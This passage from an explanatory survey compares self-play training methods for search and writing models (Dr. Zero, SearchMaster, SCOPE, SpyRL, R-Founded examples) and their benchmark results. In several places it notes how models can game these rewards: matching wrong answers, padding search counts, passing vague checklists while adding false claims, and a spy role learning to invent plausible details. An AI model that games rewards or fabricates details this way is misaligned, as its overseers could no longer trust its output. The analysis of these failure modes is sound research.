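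Dr. Zero has no separate check like the one in *Search Self-play*. The proposer's instructions require support for every hop, and a question earns no difficulty reward unless at least one of five solver attempts matches the recorded answer. The reward is highest when exactly one matches. A question with a wrong recorded answer that the solver matches once therefore earns as much difficulty reward as a hard question with a correct one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that these measures reduce incorrect and ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them.

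The 3-billion-parameter version gave the exact answer 32.6% of the time across seven question-answering benchmarks. Search-R1, which trained on human-written questions and answers, scored 32.7%, and R-Zero with a search tool scored 25.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 37.2%, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1.

Removing the starting document lowered the average score more than removing any other component the team tested. After one round, the 3B model averaged 30.4% with the document and 24.5% without it. Both versions could use the search engine, so search access alone was not enough to reach the higher score. The starting documents also gave the proposer varied subjects to work from.

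Performance plateaued even with search. The 7B model scored 36.6%, 37.2% and 36.0% over three rounds, and further training brought little or no improvement to either model.

Yue and colleagues also reduced the compute needed to train the proposer. GRPO would normally require several questions from each document and several solver attempts at each question, 20 outputs in all. Dr. Zero generates one question per document and compares its reward with those of other questions that have the same number of hops, which takes six outputs. This used 33 GPU-hours per round instead of 85, and the final average was about the same.

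### Questions that only appear to need several searches

A question can mention several facts but require only one to answer. "Which river flows through the city where the composer of *Fidelio* was born?" requires linking the opera to Beethoven, Beethoven to Bonn, and Bonn to the Rhine. "Which composer, born in a city on the Rhine, wrote *Fidelio*?" contains almost the same facts, but you can answer it from a single page about the opera.

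Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchMaster*, call the second kind pseudo multi-hop. Their proposer has to write out a chain of evidence across documents before it writes the question. Each candidate must then pass four filters:

- The proposer searched and opened enough documents.
- The question, answer and chain are all present, and the chain has at least two items.
- A frozen copy of the starting model judges the question valid, the answer supported and the chain logical.
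- The frozen copy can't answer the question without searching.

The last filter removes the questions from memory that the check in *Search Self-play* allows. It doesn't remove questions that need only one page.

Tan and colleagues had another model, GLM-5, classify 10,000 generated questions from each of three versions:

| Version | Needs several documents | Only appears to | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
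| Untrained model, ordinary instructions | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Untrained model, evidence chain | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained model, evidence chain | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

Even after training, about a fifth of the questions were shallow or invalid by GLM-5's judgement.

The proposer's reward also favours questions that take more searching. If the solver succeeds in some but not all of its eight attempts, the reward before any penalty is

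0.2 + 0.8 × min(h / 10, 1),

where h is the smallest number of different search queries in any successful attempt. If three attempts succeed after 3, 7 and 9 queries, h is 3 and the reward is 0.44. The formula uses the minimum because one quick success is enough to show that the question has a shortcut.

With a reward based only on the success rate, h (the number of searches the solver made) settled at 2 to 3 as the solver improved. With the new reward, it stayed between 8 and 10. This may overstate the difficulty, because h includes any searches the solver didn't need. The solver isn't penalized for extra searches, so h could also rise because it searches more than it needs to.

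A separate penalty applies when an agent opens more than 1.5 documents per search. Without it, both roles opened more and more documents. In the attempts with the most openings, 56.3% of the extra openings were of documents the solver had already seen.

SearchMaster raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 30.1% to 60.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult search questions. A simpler version with the same filters reached 45.2%, half the total gain. Adding the evidence chain to that version raised the score to 53.3%, adding the search-based reward instead raised it to 52.9%, and adding both raised it to 57.7%. The penalty for opening documents added the remaining 2.5 points. The model also improved on five benchmarks that use the live web, though it had trained only on a stored collection.

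### Checklists written from a source document

A request for a travel plan or a research summary has no single correct answer to extract, so *SCOPE* uses a rubric, a checklist of what a good response should contain. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the source document and writes the checklist. The solver sees only the task, searches for information and writes a response. The frozen copy then marks each item as met or not, and the solver's main reward is the share of items met.

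The document comes from outside, but a model decides what matters in it and whether the response covers it.

For an article about a flood, a checklist item such as "explains the consequences" would be weak, because almost any response on the subject would pass. A better checklist might require the date, the number of homes destroyed and the cost of repairs, so that the solver has to find those facts.

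The team varied the size of the model used for each of the judge's jobs, writing checklists and marking responses, with Qwen3-8B as the solver. Changing the marking model from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the benchmark average by only 0.7 points. Using a 4B model to write the checklists lowered the average by 2.8 points, while a 32B model raised it by only 0.5. The 4B model often left out facts specific to the document, so its checklists were too easy to satisfy.

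Over three rounds, all three models' average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks rose. The comparison models were trained on about 9,000 prompts from existing datasets, with checklists from stronger models.

| Starting model | Before training | Existing prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

GPT-5.4 mini scored these responses, so the gains partly reflect how it grades. Scores also rose by 7.8 to 13.8 points on seven sets of short factual questions with known answers, which makes it less likely that the models had only learned a style that judges score highly.

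Qwen3-8B was still improving after six rounds, when its average reached 44.8, but the gains were getting smaller. The improvement also depended on SCOPE's length penalty and on its checks that keep tasks tied to their documents. The penalty reduces the reward for responses longer than 1,024 tokens, because the judge tends to score long responses higher. Without it, the average fell to 32.8 in the third round, below its starting level. Without the document checks, the average fell to 37.4.

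A detailed checklist still covers only part of a response. A solver can include every fact on the list about the flood, add a false claim about its cause and get full marks if no item mentions the cause.

### Finding the writer with missing information

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpyRL, which replaces the checklist with a game. Several players get the same writing task, such as summarising a report. One player, the "spy", receives a version of the report with important parts missing, while the others receive the full report. The players then read one another's summaries and vote on who the spy is.

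The system assigned the spy role, so it can check whether each vote is right. A player earns 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise. This score is exact, but it rewards players only for detecting the spy, not for their writing.

The writing reward depends on the votes. If the spy receives m votes and the other players receive an average of c, the spy's reward is −β(m − c). The other players split β(m − c) equally, and each also loses λ for every vote they receive above c or gains λ for every vote below it. The constants β and λ scale these rewards.

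Suppose there are four players, both constants are 1, and the spy gets two votes. Two of the other players get one vote each and the last gets none. The spy's reward is −1.33, the two players with one vote get 0.11 each, and the player with none gets 1.11. The rewards sum to zero, as in chess, but they depend on the voters' opinions. Wang and colleagues label the writing rewards as non-verifiable in their pseudocode.

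The voters therefore act as a learned grader trained on exact results, much like AlphaZero's value network, which learns from the results of finished games. However, AlphaZero's designers want to improve its chess results themselves, while the spy's identity is only a clue to the quality of the writing. If the voters wrongly suspect the writer of a good summary, their reward corrects their guess about the spy, but nothing corrects a wrong opinion about style among the players who had the full report.

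The clue is probably most useful for summaries. A summary that omits the main finding is worse and also looks like the spy's work, and voters with the full report can check its claims. For stories, quality is less closely tied to the votes. An original story may attract votes because it differs from the rest, and a dull one may avoid them. The spy also gets a higher reward for covering gaps convincingly, which could teach the model to invent plausible details.

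Wang and colleagues found that texts with more votes against them tended to be of lower quality. This supports the method, but the relationship could weaken as the writers learn to avoid votes. Wang and colleagues report win rates for Qwen3-8B of 75.4% in summarisation and 77.3% in creative writing. They also report gains on seven maths benchmarks of 6.16% for Qwen3-8B and 8.97% for Qwen3-4B. The maths results are easier to interpret because a win rate depends on what the judge prefers.

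### A few human examples as an anchor

Another system, R-Few, anchors the proposer with a small set of human-written examples. These show what kinds of question people consider worth asking, which can keep the proposer from drifting towards strange or repetitive ones. Yu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the number of examples matters, since the large increase in diversity came when the prompts drew on a whole dataset.

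Examples provide weaker grounding than a document in one respect, because a document can contain the answer to a new question, while an example gives only the answer to its own question. A proposer could copy the style of a good algebra problem and still write one with no solution, so the system needs another way to check each new question and its answer.

The table sets out what each outside source can establish and what can still go wrong.

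| Method | Outside source | What it certifies | Remaining way to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Stored documents | What the passage says | The model misreads the passage, or the passage is false |
| Search Self-play | Known answers and retrieved pages | The intended answer and the text of the evidence | Another answer also fits, or the solver didn't need the evidence |
| Dr. Zero | A starting document and retrieved pages | The text of the evidence | The proposer connects the facts wrongly and the solver repeats the error |
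| SearchMaster | A stored document collection | The text of the evidence | The frozen model accepts a shallow or unsupported question |
| SCOPE | Source documents and retrieved pages | The text behind the checklist | The checklist is vague, or misses a false claim |
| SpyRL | A secretly assigned role | Which player had missing information | Writers avoid votes without writing better |
| R-Few | A few human-written examples | The examples themselves | A new question is faulty or has a wrong answer |
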